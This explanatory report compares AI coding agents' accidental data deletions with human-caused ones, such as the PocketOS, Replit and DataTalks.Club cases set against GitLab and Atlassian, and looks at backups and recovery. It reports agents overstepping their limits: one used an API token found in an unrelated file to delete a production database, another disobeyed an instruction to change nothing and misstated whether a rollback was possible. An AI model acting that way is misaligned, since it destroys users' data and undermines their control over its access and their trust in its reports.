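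The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a loss at the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, where the director of a project to preserve inscriptions digitally had asked Claude Code to clear a cache. The blog again attributes the loss to a quoting error, relying on an issue from the bug tracker. *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files* (yurukusa, 2026) lists further issues, including one concerning 1,500 deleted files totalling about 50 GB. In another, an automatic mode reportedly approved the deletion of a user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers, without showing a prompt. The article promotes its author's tool for blocking such commands, and its short summaries don't establish how much any of these users recovered.

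### What each system kept by default

The agents' errors in the Replit and Antigravity deletions were about the same size. According to the agents' accounts, each ran one command that was far more destructive than it expected. The service that hosted Lemkin's database kept the old data where the agent could not access it, whereas Tassos had to rely on copies he had made himself and probably lost whatever he had not copied.

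A deletion on a home computer can also be easy to reverse if the files are stored with an online service. In early 2026, Nick Davidov, who runs a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. According to Docker, the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, at least 15,000 files, and bypassed the Mac's Trash. Davidov was able to restore them because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

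Davidov had given permission to delete only temporary Office files, so his agent came closer than Tassos's to breaking an instruction. He still had the better chance of recovery, because iCloud's retention window applied whether or not the agent had disobeyed.

Version control can make a similar mistake easy to reverse. A programmer in the discussion on frontpage posted part of a session in which Claude deleted a whole file while trying to remove one unused function. Claude detected the error and restored the file with an undo command. This worked because the programmer had told it to save a version after every terminal command.

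There is no published report that Gupta, Tassos or LovesWorkin had forbidden their agents to delete anything. The deletion at Replit went against the user's instructions, but these deletions, including the apparent one in Gupta's case, only went beyond them. The agents were also doing recognisable parts of their assigned tasks. For example, three of the four items in LovesWorkin's command were plausible targets. A model that obeyed prohibitions perfectly could have made the same mistakes, and it would have needed to check its paths more carefully to avoid them.

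A sandbox limited to the project folder would have prevented the deletion of Tassos's drive and LovesWorkin's home directory, whatever path the agent wrote. It would not have protected files inside the project, which the agent must be able to change to work. Those files need copies somewhere the agent's next command doesn't touch. File History, a Windows feature, saves older versions to another drive, but the owner has to turn it on. The command that emptied Tassos's drive named only `d:\`, so it did not affect his other drive.

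## Cases in which the agent could also delete the backups

Lemkin's old database and Davidov's photographs survived because the agents' commands did not affect copies of them. In early 2026, agents working for two small organisations deleted their data and the backups too. Both got their data back, but from copies that they couldn't see in their accounts and that only the hosting provider could restore.

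### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), describes what followed:

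1. The agent found a credential mismatch, meaning that some login detail was not the one the system expected.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that holds a database's files.
3. It needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of a volume. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

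Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Customers could schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups, which Railway kept for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively, but deleting the volume removed them even if those periods hadn't ended.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea that it could also delete volumes. No one had given the agent the token for this task, but the agent could read the file that contained it.

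A filter on dangerous commands could easily have missed this one, because it begins with `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, and `volumeDelete` appears only in the body of the request.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. As with the Replit confession, no one can verify this. The agent also wrote that it had broken its rules, and it quoted two of them. The first prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not requested. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the agent violated the rule's evident purpose more than its wording. The second prohibits guessing, and the agent clearly broke it if its account is true. Nobody appears to have told the agent to leave volumes alone, so the deletion mainly went beyond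 its instructions.

### What PocketOS rebuilt and what Railway restored

On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane doesn't say where he had kept it. He restored it and spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct their bookings from calendars, email confirmations and payment records from the payment processor Stripe. Stripe was still billing businesses that had signed up in the past three months, but their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected cleaning up that mismatch alone to take weeks.

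He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. The first report in Tom's Hardware described months of data as wiped out.

Railway then recovered the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that the customer was "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway had published Abdelwahab's account by 1 May, so the full recovery took at most a week. Until the recovery, the rental companies worked with a three-month gap in their records.

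Abdelwahab doesn't say outright which copy Railway used. He describes "disaster backups" that Railway keeps offsite for every customer, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He also writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable", which could mean Railway had only hidden them. Either way, Crane could not see the copy and did not know Railway could restore it. With only the backup he controlled, he would have lost three months of records.

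### Recovery at the provider's discretion

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had sent the same request by mistake. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database with two volumes attached. The customer meant to remove one but deleted the other, which held the production data. When the customer asked whether Railway had its own snapshot, a Railway employee answered that `volumeDelete` "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The thread on Railway's forum records no recovery.

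An agent caused a similar loss that same week. On 10 April, thwu1 reported that Claude Code had deleted a Railway project along with its databases (*My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*, 2026). The source code was safe on GitHub, but the customer never received the email that Railway normally sends with a link for restoring a deleted volume. Other users found no way to get the databases back, and one believed that the backups had been deleted with the volumes. The thread closed without a recovery, although Railway may have helped the customer privately.

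These outcomes are hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's account. If Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, it probably had copies of these volumes. Those copies may have been missing or too old, or the staff may not yet have known how to restore a single volume from them. Crane's post had also attracted wide attention, but no one has shown that this got his data back.

Railway has continued to refuse such requests. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, July 2026) describes how a user asked an agent to set up LiteLLM, a program for connecting apps to language models, next to a live app. The agent created a new database for LiteLLM but entered the production database's address in LiteLLM's settings, so LiteLLM overwrote the production data. The user was on Railway's cheaper Hobby plan and had no backup. Railway's support bot refused to restore anything because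 Railway's policy excludes actions that users initiate, including "actions taken by the Agent on your behalf".

The bot also told denseflux that Hobby customers could turn on backups. The user replied with a screenshot showing that only Pro customers could, and the bot apologised. The user expected to spend many hours, if not days, retyping the data.

In another thread, *Volume data loss*, a customer with empty tables asked whether Railway held any copy that did not appear in the dashboard. The bot answered that automatic snapshots were not available to restore the data, and didn't mention disaster backups. Customers therefore can't rely on Railway to recover their data just because it recovered PocketOS's database.

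### DataTalks.Club and the missing state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data engineering. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), which he published in his newsletter under the name alexeyondata, gives a timeline of the course platform's deletion.

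Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. `terraform plan` lists the differences between the description and the state file, `terraform apply` builds whatever the state file lacks, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in it. If the state file is missing, Terraform treats a running system as if it did not exist.

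In February 2026 Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS with the help of Claude Code. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate. He put them in one Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then happened as follows:

1. At about 22:00 on Thursday 26 February, he had the agent run Terraform from a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform began building a second copy of infrastructure that already existed.
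2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool, so that it could delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
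5. The agent reported that it could not finish the deletion this way and would run `terraform destroy`, which it called cleaner and simpler. He thought this was logical and let it go ahead.

At about 23:00, Terraform deleted the production database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers. With the newer state file, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only the duplicates. The command was the same either way, so Grigorev could not have seen the danger by reading it. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for a person to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation.

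### The snapshot that only AWS could see

AWS had been taking a snapshot of the database at 02:00 every night. When Grigorev looked for the latest one, the list was empty. The event log still showed that AWS had made the snapshot, but he couldn't open it. AWS support later confirmed that all the snapshots were gone from his account, because the deletion request had been to delete everything.

Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff replied in about 40 minutes. They had found a snapshot that he could not see in his account. They tried to restore it during a phone call, then passed the problem to an internal team. AWS finished restoring the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows, and Grigorev says AWS restored everything.

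He doesn't say when the snapshot was taken. If it was the one from 02:00 on Thursday, students' submissions from the following 21 hours would have been missing. He also doesn't explain why AWS still had the snapshot, though a hidden delay of the kind Google calls lazy deletion would account for it. He had a plan for rescuing the course in progress if AWS found nothing, but the records of earlier courses would have been lost for good.

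Grigorev assumed his nightly snapshots would remain if the database was deleted, but the copy that survived was one he did not know about. He was better off than Railway's customers in that he could pay for a support plan with a one-hour response time, but AWS had not promised him that the copy would exist.

### Who was to blame

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affect every customer who keeps production data there. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that he put more emphasis on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. He left the model's own responsibility for a later article. He says little about his own part, which included leaving the token in a file and having no recent backup outside Railway. Users in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database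 backups from volume delete?* were less forgiving. One wrote that customers should be fine as long as they didn't leave such a key "in a random file".

Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's API lacked the 48-hour window that its dashboard already gave customers to undo the deletion of a volume. He also concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens made it too easy to choose the broadest kind. But he stresses that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database", and that it bypassed protections Railway had built.

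Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and Crane's had access to the whole account. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes limits on where these tokens work but mentions none on which operations they allow. A token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to the production environment, where it could presumably also have deleted the production volume. Restricting tokens by operation, as Crane proposed, would have stopped the request.

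Abdelwahab also argues that a human can tell production from staging, while an agent often can't. This is a weak defence of the API, because antjanlaban knew which data mattered and had still deleted the wrong volume with the same request less than two weeks earlier.

The agent's conduct is still the clearest failure by a model in the cases so far. It ran into an obstacle, looked for a credential no one had given it, and used that credential to delete something it had not identified. If it had stopped and asked about the mismatch, it would have deleted nothing. Railway's design then determined how much damage the mistake did. Crane knew of the loss within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time to undo it.

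Crane bases his case against Cursor on the company's advertising, quoting documentation that describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production systems. He also cites a Cursor team member who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in how the product enforced its read-only planning mode. Neither fact explains why the guardrails failed to stop this request. Cursor and Anthropic do not appear to have published their own accounts.

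Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, never fully testing his backups, and making the database too easy to delete. The sequence of events largely supports this, since he overruled the agent's advice to keep the projects apart, and he let the final command run. But the agent also replaced a state file when he had asked it only for a comparison, and then proposed a command that depended on that file.

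Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the loss of the database. Terraform could not have destroyed the production system until the missing state file was back, because without the file it had no record of that system.

### Putting a backup out of reach

A backup is safe from an agent only if the agent neither has nor can find a credential that can delete it. The PocketOS agent found one. Suppose a company sends a copy of its database to a second provider every night. If the password for that account allows only uploads, the company loses at most a day's work when an agent deletes the main database. But if the company keeps a password with full rights in a file on the laptop where the agent runs, the agent could delete the backup too.

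Railway responded by keeping a volume for 48 hours after a deletion through the API, a change it announced in its changelog of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays the deletion of the backups. An agent with the same token could still start the same deletion, but the owner would have two days to cancel it.

Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is true only of deleting a volume. A week after the change, a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, explained that the delay doesn't apply if someone empties a volume and keeps using it. The delay also couldn't help denseflux, whose volume still existed but held the wrong data. For production databases, Railway now recommends combining volume backups and point-in-time recovery with exports that customers make themselves and can store anywhere. It describes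 these exports as the one layer that customers control "end to end".

According to Abdelwahab, Railway's built-in agent only prepares destructive changes, which the user must then approve. This seems to have worked in the case danniel-porto (2026) described in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*. The agent told the user it had erased the volume, but Railway's support bot pointed out that the screenshots showed the change as "Discarded", so Railway had never carried it out. Another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the same agent had replaced a production disk with an empty one. That thread was marked as solved without a reply, and it is unclear whether the data was recovered.

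Grigorev made several changes, which protect against different things:

- He created backups that Terraform does not manage, so `terraform destroy` will not delete them. An agent with his AWS credentials could still delete them with other commands.
- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He notes that anyone with access can switch it off from the command line, so it stops accidents but not a determined attempt.
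- Each night a script builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. This tests whether the backup works, and leaves a recent copy ready for use.
- Claude Code can no longer run commands or write files in his Terraform work. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

Only the last change puts the backups out of the agent's reach, and it makes using an agent much less convenient. Grigorev is also considering separate AWS accounts for development and production, which would let an agent work freely in one without being able to touch the other. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

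### Partial and failed recoveries later in 2026

A deletion in July 2026 shows why blocking commands by name is difficult. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article in Russian, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties first. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database.

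Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Someone asked to approve a command called "diff" would have had little reason to expect this. After the reset, the agent stopped, reported that it had destroyed the database and accepted the blame. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site and refill the database.

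William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, fared better later in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) reports that he asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and that it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Unlike the Replit agent, Claude directed its user to an existing copy. It told him that it had not restored the files and asked whether he could get them back from Dropbox, his online storage service, and he could.

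Of the reported losses without a recovery, the largest is also the one in which an agent's involvement is least certain. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* (2026) cites anonymous sources quoted in the newspaper Aftonbladet, who claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again.

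TV4 disputes the agent's role. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first blamed a technical fault. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted independently and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup system. Later the same day, TV4 announced that its investigation, which it has not published, had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff had no working backup from which to restore the edit, whether a person or an agent deleted it.

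## Human engineers with the same access

Whoever deleted TV4's season, whether a person or an agent, needed the same access to Mastiff's server. If the environment explanation is right, and permissions and backups determine how much harm a deletion does, well-meaning engineers with an agent's access should sometimes cause losses as large as an agent's. The difference would have to come from the agents if people with such access had only caused small losses. Several large companies have published detailed reports on accidental deletions by their own staff, and Amazon has used the comparison with people to defend its coding agent.

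### Amazon's outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them their spending. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the company had had at least two such outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

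Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a user or program can take on) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or with a manual action. It also called the claim of a second outage at AWS entirely false.

In both Amazon's account of the outage and its employees' account, the agent worked with an engineer's unusually broad access. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, and the company accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence. It told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. They also said the changes did not need a second person's approval, as they normally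 would. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The Financial Times' sources describe who chose the deletion, while Amazon explains why nothing blocked it, so both could be right. Amazon's claim that a person could have done the same is almost certainly true, because a permission system checks the role and not who is using it. That doesn't show that a person would have done it, since an engineer who knew the service might have repaired the fault in place, or built the new environment before removing the old one. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent deleted a production environment.

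Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but has not released it. Four facts would go a long way towards settling the dispute:

- What the engineer asked for. If the request was to rebuild the environment, a person made the choice.
- Whether Kiro showed the deletion to the engineer and waited for approval. Amazon says it asks by default, but users can change which actions it takes without asking, and Amazon hasn't said how this engineer had set it.
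- What the role should have allowed. If the correct role also permitted the deletion, the misconfiguration doesn't explain the outage.
- How engineers had fixed the same fault before.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the new safeguards cast some doubt on Amazon's claim of simple user error. The safeguards are weak evidence either way, since a company would also introduce peer review after an entirely human mistake.

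No one has reported any loss of customer data, but customers couldn't use the service for 13 hours. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. An AWS outage two months earlier, in October, lasted about as long but did far more harm. It took many customers' apps and websites offline for 15 hours, including ChatGPT. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software.

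### An AWS developer's deletion in 2012

On 24 December 2012, a developer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) accidentally ran a maintenance process on the production data of Elastic Load Balancing, the service that spreads incoming traffic across an application's servers. The process deleted some of the configuration data for customers' load balancers. According to AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012), the developer didn't notice the mistake, and the team spent hours trying to work out why some requests worked and others failed. At the worst point, 6.8% of running load balancers had problems.

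The team's first attempt to restore the data took several hours and failed. A second attempt succeeded at 02:45 on Christmas morning, and the team merged in the changes that the system had made since the deletion. AWS announced that the service was operating normally at 12:05, nearly 24 hours after the mistake. Its summary mentions no permanent loss of data.

AWS normally required approval each time someone needed access to production data. It had made an exception for a few developers whose manual work it was still automating, and had wrongly made their access permanent. AWS wrote that approval for each access "would have prevented" the deletion.

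This supports Amazon's argument that a person with too much access can cause an outage like the one in 2025. It also makes that outage harder to excuse, because AWS had identified requiring a second person's approval as the remedy 13 years earlier. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that, "AI or not", no one should have had so much access without peer review.

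### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. In January 2017 it kept the site's database on one server, the primary, with a live copy on another, the secondary. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load made the secondary fall too far behind to catch up. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened next:

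1. To rebuild the secondary, an engineer emptied its data folder and started a program that copies the database over from the primary.
2. The program hung without giving a reason. After about half an hour of failed attempts, one engineer suspected that they had left stray files in the folder, but wasn't sure.
3. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer emptied the folder again, this time on the primary by mistake.
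4. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command. In its first notice, GitLab (2017) wrote that about 4.5 GB remained of roughly 300 GB.

The copying program hadn't failed; it waits silently until the primary begins to send data. A colleague who knew this wasn't around, and GitLab's instructions didn't mention it.

The engineers then looked for a backup. A daily job was supposed to upload one to Amazon's storage service, but they found nothing there. The job used a version of the backup program that was too old for the database, so it stopped with an error every time. It emailed warnings, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had never turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed its other backups were sufficient. The engineers couldn't restore from the secondary either, because they had already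 emptied it.

GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy made for another purpose. The company took a daily snapshot to fill its staging database, and the latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old. But about six hours before the deletion, the engineer who later emptied the wrong folder had taken an extra snapshot to test a new database setup. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the staging system ran on cheap, slow disks.

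GitLab lost the changes that users made to the database after 17:20. It gives both 23:30 and midnight as the end of the period affected. It estimates that the loss affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

An agent running the same command in the same terminal would have caused the same loss. The engineer's mistake also resembles the one PocketOS's agent described, in which a deletion meant for a less important system destroyed the production database.

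GitLab responded with hourly snapshots, automated tests of its backups, a named owner for data durability and clearer labels showing which server an engineer is using. It chose not to concentrate on blocking particular commands, arguing that a safer version of `rm` would protect against one mistake but not against the many other ways to lose data.

### Atlassian's reviewed script

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, had much better backups than GitLab and still took two weeks to recover. In April 2022 it wanted to remove a retired app from its customers' sites. A site holds a customer's Atlassian products. One team asked another to run a deletion script, but supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the IDs of the app on those sites. The deletion system accepted both kinds of ID and didn't warn the engineers which kind it had received. On 5 April, the script deleted 883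 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

Atlassian (2022) had several checks in place, and each missed the error for a different reason:

- A colleague reviewed the script, but the review covered which function it called and how, not what the numbers referred to.
- Engineers tested the script in staging, where the wrong numbers didn't exist.
- They first ran it on 30 real sites, which worked because someone had collected those numbers before the misunderstanding.
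- Monitoring software raised no alarm, because the script deleted the sites through a normal procedure.

Atlassian kept backups for 30 days in a form that no one could alter, and could restore any database to a chosen moment. It used them to restore most data to five minutes before the deletion. For 57 customers, it first restored some databases to an earlier point and later recovered the rest of their data. Atlassian therefore met its recovery point objective of one hour, but it missed its recovery time objective. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April.

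Recovery was slow because Atlassian had practised restoring whole databases and single sites, but not hundreds of sites at once. Each database held the data of many customers, most of whom were still using their sites, so engineers had to extract and restore the deleted customers' records without disturbing anyone else's. Their first method created a new site for each deleted one, with new ID numbers. It had about 70 steps and took around 48 hours for each batch, so the work would have lasted three weeks. On 9 April they proposed a second method that reused the old numbers, which removed more than half of the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours.

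The script had also deleted the contact details of the people who ran the sites, so Atlassian couldn't reach many of its customers. Most of them couldn't use its support form either, because it required the address of an existing site.

In a November follow-up, Atlassian (2022) wrote that it had reduced the number of services that could delete data and was preparing to add a delay before any site is deleted. Railway made a similar change after the PocketOS case.

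### UniSuper and the blank field

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a private cloud in 2024 although no one had given a command to delete it. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google staff set up the cloud and left one field blank. The system defaulted to a one-year term. When the term ended, the system deleted the cloud without the warning that Google would have sent if the customer had requested the deletion. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that members couldn't use the fund's online services for nine days.

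UniSuper (2024), in a joint statement with Google, said that it had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion removed both. It credited backups "with an additional service provider" with minimising the loss of data, but gave no figures. Google later gave a different account, describing a single private cloud spread over two zones in one region. It said that the automatic deletion did not remove backups in Google's own storage service in the same region, and that these were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. It is therefore unclear how much the recovery depended on a second company.

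### Agents and people side by side

The table compares three cases involving agents with the four that people caused. Recovery times start at the deletion, except in the Replit case, where only the time of discovery is known.

| Case | Reach of the deletion | Surviving copy | Data lost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 (agent) | Live database | Older versions kept by the platform | None reported | About a day |
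| AWS Cost Explorer, 2025 (agent, disputed) | One service's environment | Not disclosed | None reported | 13 hours |
| PocketOS, 2026 (agent) | Database and its backups | Copy held by the provider | None reported | Up to a week |
| AWS, 2012 (person) | Load balancer records | Snapshot | None reported | Nearly 24 hours |
| GitLab, 2017 (person) | Primary database | Extra snapshot for staging | About six hours of changes | About 18 hours |
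| Atlassian, 2022 (people) | 883 customer sites | Unalterable backups | Up to five minutes | 3 to 14 days |
| UniSuper, 2024 (people) | Private cloud | Backups outside it | Not stated | Nine days |

The people in these cases did at least as much damage as the agents. Of the seven cases, only GitLab's involved a large permanent loss that the owner has acknowledged, and Atlassian's deletion affected far more organisations than any of the agents' did. The environment explanation predicts this. After the deletion, the outcome depended on which copies existed and how quickly someone could restore them.

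However, the sample is biased because companies write long postmortems about their worst incidents, which leaves out small human errors. The organisations also differ in size. Atlassian had more than 450 support engineers checking restored sites around the clock, while Crane had to wait for his provider.

The postmortems also tend to favour the environment explanation by design. Atlassian writes that people don't cause incidents and that "systems allow for mistakes to be made". GitLab used the five whys, in which investigators keep asking for the cause behind each cause, which usually takes them from a person's action to a procedure the company can fix. These are sensible ways to prevent a repeat, but they can't show that the person's judgement didn't matter, because the investigators decided in advance not to dwell on it. Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer such an explanation,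 since it sells Kiro.

### What people do before the command

The comparison is weaker on how often a destructive command runs in the first place. The AWS developer, the GitLab engineer and the Atlassian team all used permissions that their employers had given them for such work, but got the target wrong. PocketOS's agent, however, used a token that no one had given it for the task, and Replit's agent disobeyed an instruction to change nothing. A person given the same task as PocketOS's agent might not have searched other files for a token, and so might never have been able to delete the volume.

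People are also supposed to stop and ask when they are unsure, but they don't do so reliably. The GitLab engineer wasn't sure why the copying program had hung and went ahead anyway. An agent can follow a stricter rule than people do. With its default settings, Kiro asks before every action. It is harder to get an agent to do routine steps alone and still recognise when it should ask. Controlled tests can measure how often models take steps they should have asked about, which a handful of incidents cannot.

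Once a deletion starts, people have little advantage in speed. The GitLab engineer reacted almost at once and saved less than 2% of the data. Atlassian received its first customer complaint eight minutes after the script started. If the script worked at a steady pace, stopping it then would have saved almost two-thirds of the sites, but the company didn't connect the complaint to the script until after it had finished. The better chance to intervene comes before the deletion. The GitLab engineers struggled with the copying program for half an hour, long enough for a better-informed colleague to have stepped in. An agent can run into a problem and delete data before anyone else knows about the problem.

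Agents can also do far more work than people. Suppose an engineer deletes the wrong thing once in every 100,000 changes to production systems, and an agent has the same error rate. If the agent lets the company make five times as many changes, the company should expect five times as many mistaken deletions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates. It was also aiming for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so even an unchanged error rate could produce more outages if the tools speed up their work.

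Review by a second person would reduce the risk from both engineers and agents, if the reviewer checks the right thing. Atlassian's reviewer didn't check what the ID numbers meant. Developers may not review an agent's work at all. In a survey of 1,100 developers that TechTarget cites, 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, and it covered code rather than commands on live systems.

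In March 2026, after a series of outages at its online shop, Amazon introduced a rule specifically for AI-assisted code changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in the outages. Amazon disputes the connection, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was a user error whose impact its systems had failed to contain. Fortune, citing CNBC, reports that someone removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. These outages were separate from the one in December, so the note doesn't establish what Kiro did, but it suggests that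 some people at Amazon thought AI tools brought risks of their own.

A review rule also has to specify who counts as the second person. If a company treats an agent as an extension of the engineer, as AWS employees described, the two count as one author, and someone else has to approve the change. If it treats the agent as the author, the engineer who started it can act as the reviewer, and no one else needs to see the command. The Stack noted that AWS did not say who counts as a peer when it announced mandatory peer review.

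## What incident collections and usage data can show

No one has measured how often coding agents delete data by mistake, or how much of that data people get back. Amazon published no error rates when it defended Kiro, and the public knows of the other cases mostly because someone posted about them. Larger collections come from two organisations that keep databases of incidents involving AI, researchers who have sorted thousands of bug reports and session logs, and Anthropic, which has sampled its customers' use of agents.

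### How two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database gathers mostly news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. They accept any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident.

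The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects and classifies news stories. The OECD marks the descriptions "AI generated" and asks readers not to report them as its official views. Its written definition of an incident is stricter because it requires that an AI system led to harm, directly or indirectly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two definitions.

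The AI Incident Database also hosts several schemes for labelling incidents by cause or type of harm, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none covers the whole database. One scheme, from MIT, includes a label for intent, which is "Unintentional" in the entry on Antigravity. A machine assigned this label, and the entry rests on two news articles, so the label adds nothing to what reporters already knew about whether intent or environment design explains the harm.

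### Descriptions that nobody corrected

Both databases overstate the loss in the Gemini CLI case. The AI Incident Database entry, which lists a human editor, repeats Anuraag Gupta's claim that the agent "permanently deleted" his files, but he apparently found them later. The entry lists only one report, WinBuzzer's article, although the editor's notes link to Gupta's own account on GitHub.

The machine-written description in the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* goes further and presents "irreversible data loss" as an established fact. It also combines Gupta's case with a separate security flaw that let outsiders extract data, so anyone counting entries would count the two events as one.

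The AI Incident Database describes the Replit incident on *SaaStr*, its page about Jason Lemkin's company. The description correctly notes that the agent delayed the recovery by wrongly calling a rollback impossible. It still reports "significant data loss", although no account of the case mentions records that stayed missing.

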